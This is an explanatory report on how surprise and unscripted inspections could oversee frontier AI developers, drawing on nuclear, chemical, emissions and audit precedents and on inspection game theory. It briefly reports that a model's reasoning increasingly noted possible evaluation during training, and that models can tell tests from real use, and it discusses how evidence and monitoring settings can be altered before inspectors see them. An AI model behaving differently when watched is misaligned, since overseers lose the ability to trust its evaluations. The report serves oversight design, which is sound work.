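# Unannounced and unscripted inspections of AI developers

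## What makes an inspection unannounced or unscripted?

An inspection is a check in which people from outside an organisation go and look for themselves, at its premises, records and equipment, and often talk to its staff. Governments inspect nuclear plants, slaughterhouses, drug factories and banks, and treaties allow international bodies to inspect the nuclear and chemical industries of whole countries. In 2026 the method reached frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outside evaluators worked briefly inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, partly so that outsiders could confirm that a slowdown in AI development was real. Nobody had yet set a standard for what a rigorous audit should involve, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors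 keep up with frontier AI development?*

The familiar arrangement is a scheduled audit, a check on a date agreed in advance, usually against a published list of requirements. This lets the organisation prepare, and preparation can turn into gaming, which means doing well on a check without having the quality it should measure. An unannounced inspection gives the inspected party no warning. Unscripted questioning means interviews in which the examiner shares no list of questions beforehand and chooses and changes them in response to the answers. An overseer can use either method without the other. They block different kinds of preparation, since managers cannot tidy up for an inspection they don't know is coming, and staff cannot rehearse answers to questions they haven't seen.

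### Notice, scope, questions, trigger, refusal

The notice period is the time between the warning and the start of the inspection. The 2022 safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, gives the notice periods for nuclear inspections. Under the IAEA's standard agreement with a state, a routine inspection requires at least a week's notice, or at least 24 hours' if the facility handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. A short-notice inspection comes with less notice than that, and an unannounced inspection comes with none before the inspectors arrive. Under a supplementary agreement, the additional protocol, inspectors already on a site can ask to see another place there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

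Inspectors can choose a date at random, so that nobody can predict it, and still give notice before they arrive. The IAEA deliberately combines random timing with short notice at fuel fabrication plants, in what it calls short-notice random inspections. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes unannounced assessments of AI developers as spot checks at a random moment within an agreed period. The developer would know that a visit might come, but not when.

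Scope is what inspectors may look at once they are inside, and the scope of the IAEA's unannounced inspection is rather narrow. It is a kind of routine inspection, so inspectors may go only to the "strategic points" that the agency and the state have specified beforehand, and see only certain records. They arrive without warning but then do a fairly predictable job: they examine the books, measure the material and check that the instruments work. To go beyond those points under the same agreement, the agency can call a special inspection, but it must consult the state first, which removes the surprise. An agreed scope can be just as restrictive at an AI company. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the one external investigation of a serious incident at OpenAI that summer had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand.

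The scope of an inspection does not determine what the inspectors will ask. An interview scheduled a month ahead can still be open-ended if the examiner follows up on the answers, and an inspector who arrives unannounced can read every question from a printed form. Some cases fall in between. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe how the evaluation organisation METR sent four AI developers a detailed questionnaire. METR designed the questions itself, but a questionnaire gives companies time to draft their answers.

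An inspection also needs a trigger, which may be the calendar, a random draw, an accident, an accusation, or a request from the inspected organisation itself. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission a review when they expect it to go well. Reviews triggered by an event, such as a jump in a model's capabilities or the failure of a safety control, look less prone to this problem. But often only the developer can see that the event has happened, so evaluators depend on the developer to tell them.

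Inspections also differ in whether the inspected party can refuse them. A US nuclear plant must permit inspection as a condition of its licence. AI developers have mostly been free to refuse, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Managed access is a middle option that lets the inspected party shield secrets while still giving inspectors what they need to settle the question. Under the IAEA's version, a state may ask for arrangements that protect, for example, commercially sensitive information, but these may not stop the agency from credibly establishing that the site holds no undeclared nuclear material.

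### Five forms of inspection

The table compares five forms of inspection on these features. The challenge inspection row follows Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and the resident inspector row follows the rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The other three rows are more approximate because practice varies by industry.

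| Form | Notice | Scope | Questions | Trigger | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled audit | Date agreed in advance | Usually a published list | Largely predictable | Calendar, contract or the inspected party | Possible wherever the audit is voluntary |
| Short-notice inspection | Hours or a few days | Often the same as for a routine visit | Checklist or open | The inspectorate | Depends on the legal basis |
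| Unannounced inspection | None | Fixed or open | Checklist or open | The inspectorate, sometimes by random draw | Depends on the legal basis |
| Challenge inspection | At least 12 hours | The site in the request and the suspected breach | Follow from the suspicion | Another party to the treaty | Not open to the inspected state |
| Resident inspector | None from day to day | Whatever relates to the licence | Open | The inspector's own judgement | Not open to the licence holder |

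A challenge inspection is one that a party to an agreement demands because it suspects another party of a breach. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state may demand one at any facility or location under another member's control. The head of the treaty organisation must pass the request to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry, so the site gets somewhat more notice than that. The accused state must let the inspectors in unless three quarters of all the members of the treaty's Executive Council vote to stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request. They can do so if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.

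This form of inspection therefore gets its strength much more from its trigger and the bar on refusal than from surprise. The accusing state must provide the information behind its suspicion. The inspectors may establish only facts relevant to that suspicion, and they must use the least intrusive methods that are effective. The accused state may protect sensitive installations unrelated to chemical weapons, but it cannot hide having done so, because the final report must assess how much access and cooperation the inspectors received.

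A resident inspector is an official stationed permanently at the inspected site. The NRC began posting them at American nuclear plants in 1978, and in 2022 it had about 150, with at least two at each plant. On an ordinary day they read the operators' logbook, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether they have any safety concerns. They do some of their inspections at night or on weekends. The NRC (2026) approved changes that would cut its baseline inspection hours by an estimated 38%, but it kept the minimum of two residents at every operating plant.

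Resident inspectors can still arrive unannounced, even though everybody at the plant knows they exist. The NRC's *§ 50.70 Inspections* (2014) gives them "immediate unfettered access" like that of regular employees, once they have shown identification and met the usual security and safety controls. It also requires the operator to ensure that nobody announces an inspector's arrival or presence to others at the plant, unless the inspector asks for it. An inspector can therefore appear in the control room without warning the crew. The text carried by the legal publisher FindLaw in January 2025, under the heading *§ 10.50.70 Inspections*, has the same wording. Residence does risk making inspectors too close to plant employees. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities with those employees and lets none of them stay at one plant for more than seven years.

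Two other arrangements are similar to this one. Supervision, which governments use for banks, is continuing oversight by officials who may demand any relevant information and use their own judgement. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within an AI developer with access like that of its own staff. This can closely resemble residence, with evaluators given a desk and a company laptop, but so far it has depended on the developer's consent.

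### What there is to inspect at an AI developer

A frontier developer's central asset is its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. During training, the company saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which record how its behaviour changed. Training logs record what went into the model and how the run proceeded, and usage logs record what people and AI agents have since done with it. Monitoring systems scan the activity of AI agents inside the company and flag harmful actions for review. Safety records include test results, incident reports and minutes of the meetings at which managers decided that a model was safe enough to use. All of this computing takes place in data centres, where an inspector could ask how much computing power goes to each project.

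Staff know things that were never written down. Charnock, Williams and colleagues expect most assessments to need systems, people and documents, so that evaluators can check one against another. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, gives priority to people, and told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

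Much of what an inspector would want to see concerns internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, in its own work. These models write code, run experiments, and help train and test other models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release; Anthropic made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) still described outside oversight of it as limited, although developers were increasingly using these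 models to automate AI research.

Public release brings rough scrutiny because users and critics notice problems and complain. Internal use gives outsiders no such signals, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). The paper contrasts this with medicines, where a drug company must send its trial protocols and results to the US regulator before and during testing, long before any patient can buy the drug. The internal version of a model may also be configured differently from the public one and have privileged access to company systems, so an outsider's tests of the public version may not apply to the internal one.

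### The usual practice: testing before release

Up to 2026, most outside scrutiny that went beyond public information consisted of testing a model before its release. The developer gave selected evaluators access through an application programming interface (API), which let their software send requests to the model and receive its replies. The evaluators tested for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and the developer might mention the results in the document it published with the model.

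Brundage and colleagues, surveying practice as of December 2025, found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user and that few saw anything beyond a model's inputs and outputs. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without inviting the evaluators back. Charnock (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, adds that evaluators often had little information and little time, and proposes three levels of access to make the differences clear. AL1, the lowest, provides inputs and outputs with minimal information about the model. AL3, the highest, provides access to the model's internals and comprehensive information. AL2 lies between them.

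Judged by the five features, testing before release is a scheduled audit that the developer can decline. The date depends on the developer's release plan, and the scope is usually a single model. Evaluators may write their own tests, but Brundage and colleagues found that even when the developer agreed to testing, it had substantial influence over timing, scope and publication.

The larger limitation is that test prompts sent through an interface can't reveal what permissions an AI agent has inside a company, what tasks people give it or whether anyone reviews the alarms, and the danger it poses depends on these. Testing a finished model can also fail to show how it behaved during training. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite the training of OpenAI's o3, during which the share of cases where the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over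 20%. Behaviour of this kind can appear in a mid-training checkpoint and leave no visible trace in the released model. A model that the company never plans to release may not undergo such testing at all.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI opened their most capable internal models to outside assessment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that they also shared non-public information about how they used those models. The scope was much broader than before, but the companies still had advance notice because the work took place by arrangement, within a set four-week window.

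Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out several problems with unannounced inspections: evaluators need vetting, company-managed devices and supervision before they can see anything sensitive, a developer might have to pause or modify a large training run to accommodate the visit, and companies may be less willing to accept such visits voluntarily. They also doubt that surprise adds much when the thing being inspected is hard to manipulate in advance. Unscripted inspections depend more on the examiner's skill, and their results are harder to compare between companies or from year to year. The question is whether removing the notice or the script makes oversight hard enough to game to justify these drawbacks.

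## How do organisations game a check they can see coming?

An organisation that knows when a check will happen and what it will cover can game it by behaving well only while somebody is measuring, showing the examiners a special version of its product, picking a lenient auditor, preparing its papers and staff, or choosing when the examination takes place. The best measurements of such gaming come from pollution control, where an independent instrument can record what happens while the regulator isn't looking. Several of these tricks have close counterparts in AI.

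### Behaving well while somebody measures

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particle pollution in outdoor air. A county that exceeds the limit faces stricter permits for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. Somebody has to collect filters from the monitoring sites and analyse them in a laboratory, so the EPA lets many sites take measurements only one day in six. It publishes the following year's dates in advance, which gives anyone who wants a low reading up to a year's notice of each measurement.

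Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure pollution on the five days in six when some monitors are off. The satellite passes over daily and estimates the particles in a column of air from their effect on sunlight. Around sites monitored one day in six, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Zou found no such gap around sites monitored every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six monitor was retired. Little else in a county follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the most likely cause.

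The average gap was only 1.6%, but that includes many places that had no reason to cheat. The gap was over 7% in counties whose recent readings had come close to the limit, and almost zero in the same counties when their air had recently been good. Pollution fell on the monitored days and then returned to normal, which is consistent with polluters cleaning up for the monitoring and relapsing afterwards.

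Zou also found a sign that local governments helped organise this. Cities issue public warnings when the air is bad and ask people to pollute less. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, a warning was 10% more likely on a monitored day. Banks that cut their risks just before a review do something similar.

The EPA could have removed the opportunity for gaming by running each site every day, with no need for surprise. According to its 1993 figures, a site cost about $21,000 a year on the one-day-in-six schedule and $41,000 on a daily one. Random dates would also have worked, but the agency chose a fixed cycle partly to avoid the cost of administering them.

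### Showing the examiners a special version

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving, and the company sold about 590,000 vehicles with such software.

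The test was easy to recognise. The Associated Press (2015) reported in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* that the EPA tested the cars only on dynamometers, which are treadmills for cars. The software could detect a dynamometer from the car's speed, steering wheel position, air pressure and other signs.

Outsiders exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third stayed within the limit except on a hilly route. The first two cars both passed the standard test at the California regulator's laboratory.

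The same Volkswagen passed its emissions test in the laboratory and failed badly on the road, so regulators could ask the company to explain the difference. Cold engines could not explain it, because the road tests began with warm engines, which normally pollute less. Thompson and colleagues warned that three cars were too few to support conclusions about diesel cars in general.

Road tests published in May 2014 found that two Volkswagen diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than US standards allowed. Volkswagen admitted only in September 2015 that its cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them, after the EPA and California had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

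Volkswagen's software could recognise the usual emissions test without any warning from the company, so an unannounced inspection would have achieved nothing if the inspectors had then run that test. The regulators lacked an unscripted test. The EPA added road testing to its programme and kept the details from carmakers. "They don't need to know," said Chris Grundler, the official in charge, as quoted in Good Morning America's *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*. AI models can also sometimes distinguish a test from real use, even when the developer has had no warning of the inspection.

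An AI company can also submit a special version of its model for testing. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which visitors type a prompt, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but Meta had tuned that version for conversation and released a different one to the public. LMArena, which runs the ranking, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released version came 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

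This was much less serious than what Volkswagen did. No rule specifically forbade customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and Meta had put the word "experimental" in the model's name. Still, the ranking would have misled readers about the model that people could download. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that a ranked model matched the one customers reached through the company's API. A safety test has the same weakness if evaluators cannot confirm that the version they test is the version in use.

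### Choosing and paying the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year to measure their emissions. The factories used to choose and pay these auditors themselves. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the area, cost around 40,000. With fees that low, some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

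Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state regulator. They took 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to a system with four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
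- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed better with the engineers' readings earned more.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the researchers also sent engineers unannounced to a sample of these plants, to compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

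Under the old system, 29% of the audits falsely reported that a plant was within the limit, and many of the false readings lay just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a report. The result held within audit firms that worked under both systems at once, so the same firms reported more honestly when somebody else hired them, paid them and checked their work. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

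The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the unannounced checks. Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to depend on each other. For example, a higher fee alone would do little if a plant could still bribe an auditor whom nobody checked.

The auditors' own visits remained scheduled in both groups, so a plant could still switch on its filters or run its boiler more gently for the day. Duflo and colleagues mention this possibility but did not measure it. The surprise in their design mainly affected the auditors, who now risked being contradicted by an engineer if they recorded a false reading.

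Random assignment may not be enough to keep an auditor independent. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* studies Chinese cities where assigned firms run the air monitoring stations, and reports a clear drop in air pollution around the time a city signs other contracts with its assigned firm. This suggests that a city can find another way to pay the people who measure its air.

Companies can also fund the AI auditors who examine them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial relationships and standardising terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. The Gujarat result supports these recommendations. An evaluator who arrives unannounced but needs the company's next contract still has a reason to write a lenient report.

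### Preparing papers and people

Charnock and colleagues argue in their work on embedded assessments that a predictable schedule also gives a developer time to curate its documents or influence what its staff say and do. They present this as a risk and give no example of it at an AI company. But Gujarat's audit reports show how far paperwork can depart from the facts when nobody checks it against them, and factory managers elsewhere have coached workers before labour inspections.

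Staff may also change their behaviour without instruction from managers. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves when evaluators are present, or move sensitive discussions to channels that the evaluators can't see. Making a visit unannounced does little to prevent this, because people can become careful within minutes of the evaluators' arrival.

Developers can also train a model for a particular test. Companies with models on Chatbot Arena could collect the prompts that visitors typed, and some collected far more than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. To measure the benefit, they trained versions of a model on different mixtures of examples. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the Arena. The benefits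 on other tasks were limited, because the model had largely learned what kinds of questions appear on this test and what kinds of answers do well.

### Choosing when to be examined

Local governments in the United States operate many of the air monitors used to judge whether they have met the federal limit, so they can switch them off. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for monitors that stopped more often on days when the local government had forecast high pollution and issued an alert. They began with a monitor in Jersey City that officials had allegedly shut down on purpose during a traffic jam in 2013. Its sampling rate was 33% lower on alert days. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors nationwide and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. These areas are a small minority, but the days missing from their records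 were probably among the most polluted.

An AI company can get a similar advantage by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena, a ranking of AI models, let some companies do this privately with unnamed versions. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the ranking, and they disclose this interest.

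Part of the advantage is pure luck. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and it may come out higher or lower than the model deserves. If a company submits *N* versions of equal quality, with estimated scores *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, then

E[max(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ)] > E[*b*ₖ] for any single version *k*,

provided that *N* is at least two and the scores vary at all. In words, the best of several scores is on average higher than a single score, even when no version is better than the others.

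Singh and colleagues tested this on the real ranking by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap could easily have arisen by chance. A company that could discard the lower score would still have moved above four other models without improving its own. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points above their average. Scores can vary more when the versions really differ. Two candidates for a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

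Developers can similarly invite voluntary safety evaluations when they expect a good result. METR's first stay inside Anthropic, for example, was a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. If inspectors pick the date, developers lose this choice, even with a month's notice.

### Comparing the notice with the time needed to hide

Surprise helps inspectors when an organisation could convincingly alter the evidence within the notice given for a scheduled audit, but not in the short time between the first warning of an unannounced visit and the inspectors seeing the evidence. If altering the evidence would take longer than the notice for a scheduled audit, the inspectors lose little by announcing their visit. Formal models of inspection add more detail, but comparing these times is enough to sort the evidence at an AI developer.

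Suppose a scheduled audit gives a month's notice, and unannounced inspectors spend an hour at reception before they see anything. The times in the table are rough judgements and would differ between companies.

| Evidence | Time needed to alter it | With a month's notice | With an hour's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policies and minutes | Hours | Staff can rewrite them | Too short for a careful rewrite |
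| What employees say | A few days | Managers can coach them | Too short for much coaching |
| AI agents' permissions and monitoring settings | Minutes | Engineers can change them | Engineers can still change them |
| Checkpoints and training logs | Minutes to delete, weeks or months to recreate | Deletion is easy, a convincing substitute is hard | Much the same |
| Safety culture | Many months | Too short to change it | Too short to change it |

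Surprise therefore helps most with documents and interviews, though an inspector may be able to do without it even there. If the company's document system keeps every earlier version, the inspector can see that somebody recently rewrote a policy. Unscripted questions make coaching less effective even if everybody knows the inspection date.

Even an hour's notice is too long for checking permissions and monitoring settings, because they can be changed in minutes. An engineer could restrict what the company's AI agents may do while the inspectors sign in, and loosen the restrictions again that evening. The inspectors would do better to read the record of who changed which permission and when, which Charnock and colleagues include among the things evaluators could examine. This works only if the people under inspection can't edit the record. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated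 monitoring for things that change fast, such as a system's configuration, mainly because findings about them go out of date quickly. Like the air monitors that run all the time, it would also leave no days unwatched.

Checkpoints are hard to fake because making a convincing substitute might require the company to repeat part of a training run. But the company can easily delete one, and an inspector who doesn't know which checkpoints existed may not notice. Requiring developers to keep their checkpoints, and to register each one outside the company when it is made, would protect this evidence better than an unexpected visit.

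A company can't build a safety culture in a month, but it can coach staff to describe one, so inspectors who rely on interviews alone are using evidence that the company can alter in days. They could instead look at what happened over the past year when an employee raised a concern or a test result threatened a release date. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep assessments for slow-changing matters like this. An announced visit would be enough, as long as the inspectors choose which decisions to follow up.

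## When does theory say that surprise works better?

Comparing the notice period with the time needed to hide evidence shows which inspections work less well when announced, but not how often inspectors should come or whether they should come at regular intervals or at random. Researchers have studied both questions since the 1960s using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Surprise works better in the early models, but a fixed timetable works better in some later ones, mainly because they make different assumptions about what an inspection can detect and what the inspector wants to achieve.

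### Why inspectors choose at random

The first inspection game came from arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the research organisation RAND, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events in a longer series, such as earth tremors that could each be a secret nuclear test. The inspector has to decide which events to examine, knowing that the other side will try to cheat on events that go unexamined.

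Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses ticket checks on Munich's public transport to show that when both sides follow fixed policies, one of them always has a reason to change. If inspectors checked every passenger, everybody would pay and the checks would seem a waste of money. If the company then stopped checking, passengers would stop paying, and checks would be worthwhile again.

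The solution is to check passengers at random, at the rate where riding without a ticket costs as much on average as buying one. This rate is the fare divided by the fine. If a ticket costs 3 and the fine is 60, inspectors should check one passenger in 20.

At exactly that rate, passengers have no reason to prefer paying, and in the game's solution some of them still cheat. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) lets the inspector announce the odds of an inspection in advance but keep the dates secret. The inspected party has already promised to obey the rules, so it can't openly threaten to break them in reply. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that an inspector who commits to a random schedule does better than one who doesn't, and that the inspected party then obeys for as long as inspections remain.

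The number of inspections remaining matters because the inspected party can count visits. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the penalty is as large as the gain from cheating. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should visit in the first period only one time in three, because an early visit leaves the inspected party free to cheat in the second. An inspectorate that always makes four visits a year has the same problem after the fourth. It can avoid this by drawing new lots for each period, so that a company inspected last month is as likely as any other to be inspected this month.

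### How much surprise is worth

Suppose a frontier developer can gain 10, say in millions of dollars, by skipping a required safety measure for a month. If inspectors catch it, it loses 40. Call the gain *g* and the loss *F*. Inspectors come in any given month with probability *p*, and if they come they detect the violation with probability *d*. The chance of getting caught is then *p* × *d*, and the developer's average gain from the violation is

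(1 − *pd*) × *g* − *pd* × *F*.

This is zero or less, so that the violation doesn't pay, when

*pd* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *F*) = 10 / 50 = 0.2.

If the inspectors arrive without warning and detect 80% of violations, they need to come in one month out of four, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. (At exactly 0.2 the developer breaks even, so a real inspectorate would come slightly more often.)

Suppose the inspectors still choose their months at random but give a few days' notice, which the developer uses to hide evidence. If it can hide three quarters of what they would have found, *d* falls to 0.2, and they must visit every month to deter violations, four times as often as without notice.

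| Share of findings the developer can hide | Chance that an inspection detects the violation | Inspections needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | One month in four |
| Half | 0.4 | Every second month |
| Three quarters | 0.2 | Every month |
| Nine tenths | 0.08 | No frequency is enough |

In the last row, even monthly inspections would catch the developer only 8% of the time, so the penalty would have to rise from 40 to 115 to compensate. In the first row, the inspectors could give notice and lose nothing. Checkpoints registered outside the company might come close to the first row, while AI agents' permissions are nearer the bottom of the table.

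### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that the penalty is credible. If the developer expects the authorities to impose it only half the time, the average loss falls to 20, and inspectors must come in five months out of twelve to deter the developer. If the average loss falls below 2.5, even a surprise inspection every month won't be enough. Even with the full penalty of 40, a developer under monthly surprise inspections would cut a corner if it could gain more than 160, perhaps by releasing a model before its rivals.

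The game fits AI developers worst on this point. Outside evaluators who come by invitation can't fine a developer, and their main sanction is an unfavourable report, if the developer lets them publish it. Developers can also refuse to be inspected, which would defeat the inspections in the example unless refusing hurt them about as much as getting caught.

The example also treats a violation as detectable only in the month when it happens. Dresher's game has the same feature, which favours surprise. If the violation leaves a record that the developer can't remove, an inspector who comes on the same day every year will still find that record.

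Real inspections may also be less random than they look. According to Avenhaus, Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, although in the game the fines should cover the cost. One likely reason is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors could check anybody. Staff at an AI company might also learn to recognise the few people qualified to inspect it, or notice when somebody books a visitor's pass for an inspector.

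Both sides also make honest mistakes. Some passengers have a valid monthly ticket but leave it at home, and the threat of a fine does little to prevent that. Inspectors may accuse an innocent company. If one inspection in ten did so, and the company lost 20 each time, the unannounced inspections in the example would have to happen in about 26% of months instead of 25%, because a company could suffer a loss even when it obeyed the rules.

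The best schedule therefore depends on the details. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study for the European Commission, lists the assumptions needed to model surprise visits to nuclear plants, such as whether the operator can observe earlier inspections and whether inspectors can miss a violation. The combinations give 36 models. One can more or less guess the best timing if inspectors never miss a violation, but not if they sometimes do. Nobody knows how often an inspector would miss a violation at an AI company, so the 80% in the example is only an illustration. The general relationship between notice, frequency and penalty is more reliable than any particular number.

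### When it helps to announce what will be checked

Inspectors can keep secret what they will look at as well as when they will come. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asks when this kind of secrecy helps. He imagines police who want to stop drivers from speeding but can't watch every road. If very few police are hiding, the chance of a fine is so low that drivers speed everywhere. If the police announce where they will be, drivers at least slow down there. With more police, hiding works better because the risk of a fine is high enough to slow drivers on every road.

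Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Students who find learning hard may give up if the exam could cover anything, so teachers should tell them exactly what it requires. Students who learn easily will study the whole subject if teachers are less specific.

In the worked example, keeping the choice of areas secret works better once inspectors can examine enough of them. Suppose a developer has ten areas of safety work, and the gain of 10 and the penalty of 40 apply to each area separately. Inspectors come every month without warning but have time to examine only one area. If they pick it at random from all ten, the chance of catching a violation in any one area is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which is below the required 0.2, so they deter nothing. If they announce that they will always pick from the same four areas, the chance in each of those rises to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, which protects those four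 but leaves the other six unprotected. If they had time to examine three areas a month, they could keep the choice secret and protect all ten, since the chance in each would be 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

Police can also concentrate their checks in short, intense crackdowns. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that it can be best to alternate at random between crackdowns and ordinary policing, and finds support for this in Belgian data on speeding.

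When people know what will be checked, they can focus their effort on that alone. Accounting firms, for example, inspect some of their own audits for quality. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, found that the partners in charge could predict when an inspection would come and which of their audits it would cover. Their teams then concentrated their effort on that audit.

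The first inspectors of AI developers would probably be few, like Lazear's thinly spread police, so they might do best to publish a short list of things to check and check them reliably. The list could include who can copy the model weights and whether the monitoring of AI agents is running. This works if the inspectors know which areas are the most dangerous. With a technology this new they may not, and a developer could neglect an unlisted area that turns out to matter. Bank regulators face a similar choice over whether to keep their stress-test models secret. An AI inspectorate could hedge by spending most of each visit on the published list and the rest on an unannounced subject. Even if the unannounced checks are too thinly spread to deter anyone, they may still find problems that nobody thought to list.

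### Preventing breakdowns and making breakthroughs

Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, ask which inspection timing motivates a worker at the lowest cost. In their model, an employer hires a worker for a long project, and the worker secretly chooses at each moment whether to work or shirk. The project ends with either a breakthrough, such as a discovery, or a breakdown, such as an accident. Work makes breakthroughs come sooner and breakdowns less likely. Inspections are costly, and the employer dismisses the worker if one detects shirking. In the simplest version, an inspection detects any shirking since the project began, so a worker who has shirked can't avoid detection by working hard just before it.

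Inspections should come at random if work mainly prevents breakdowns, and at fixed intervals if it mainly speeds up breakthroughs. Random timing here means that an inspection is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was. If the two effects are equally strong, inspections cost the same with either kind of timing.

A fixed date is a serious threat to a researcher who shirks, because shirking delays the discovery and the project will probably still be running on the day of the inspection. It is also cheap for the employer, who doesn't have to inspect if an honest researcher makes the discovery before that date.

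A nuclear plant guard who shirks may cause an accident that ends the job before a distant inspection. The guard therefore worries much less about an inspection next year than about one tomorrow. This means that choosing randomly between an early and a late date deters shirking more than fixing a date in the middle, for the same expected cost. The chance of an inspection must also stay constant over time, or the guard could relax once the risky early period has passed.

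In Ball and Knoepfle's example of preventing breakdowns, which uses made-up numbers, their formulas imply that the best random schedule costs about 24% less than the best fixed one.

Two changes to the model matter for AI. In the first, shirking doesn't always leave evidence. An inspection soon after another is then unlikely to find anything new, so inspectors should space their visits out. This makes fixed intervals best even for work that prevents breakdowns, unless neglect leads to breakdowns quickly enough. In the second, evidence disappears once the agent returns to work, so the agent can hide shirking by cramming before an inspection. If the evidence disappears fast enough, random timing is best again.

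Much of the safety work at an AI developer resembles the guard's job. Staff protect model weights from theft, limit what AI agents may do and review alarms, and they succeed when nothing happens, which favours random inspections. Research into new ways to make models safe is more like the search for a discovery, so a funder or regulator could review it on fixed dates without losing much.

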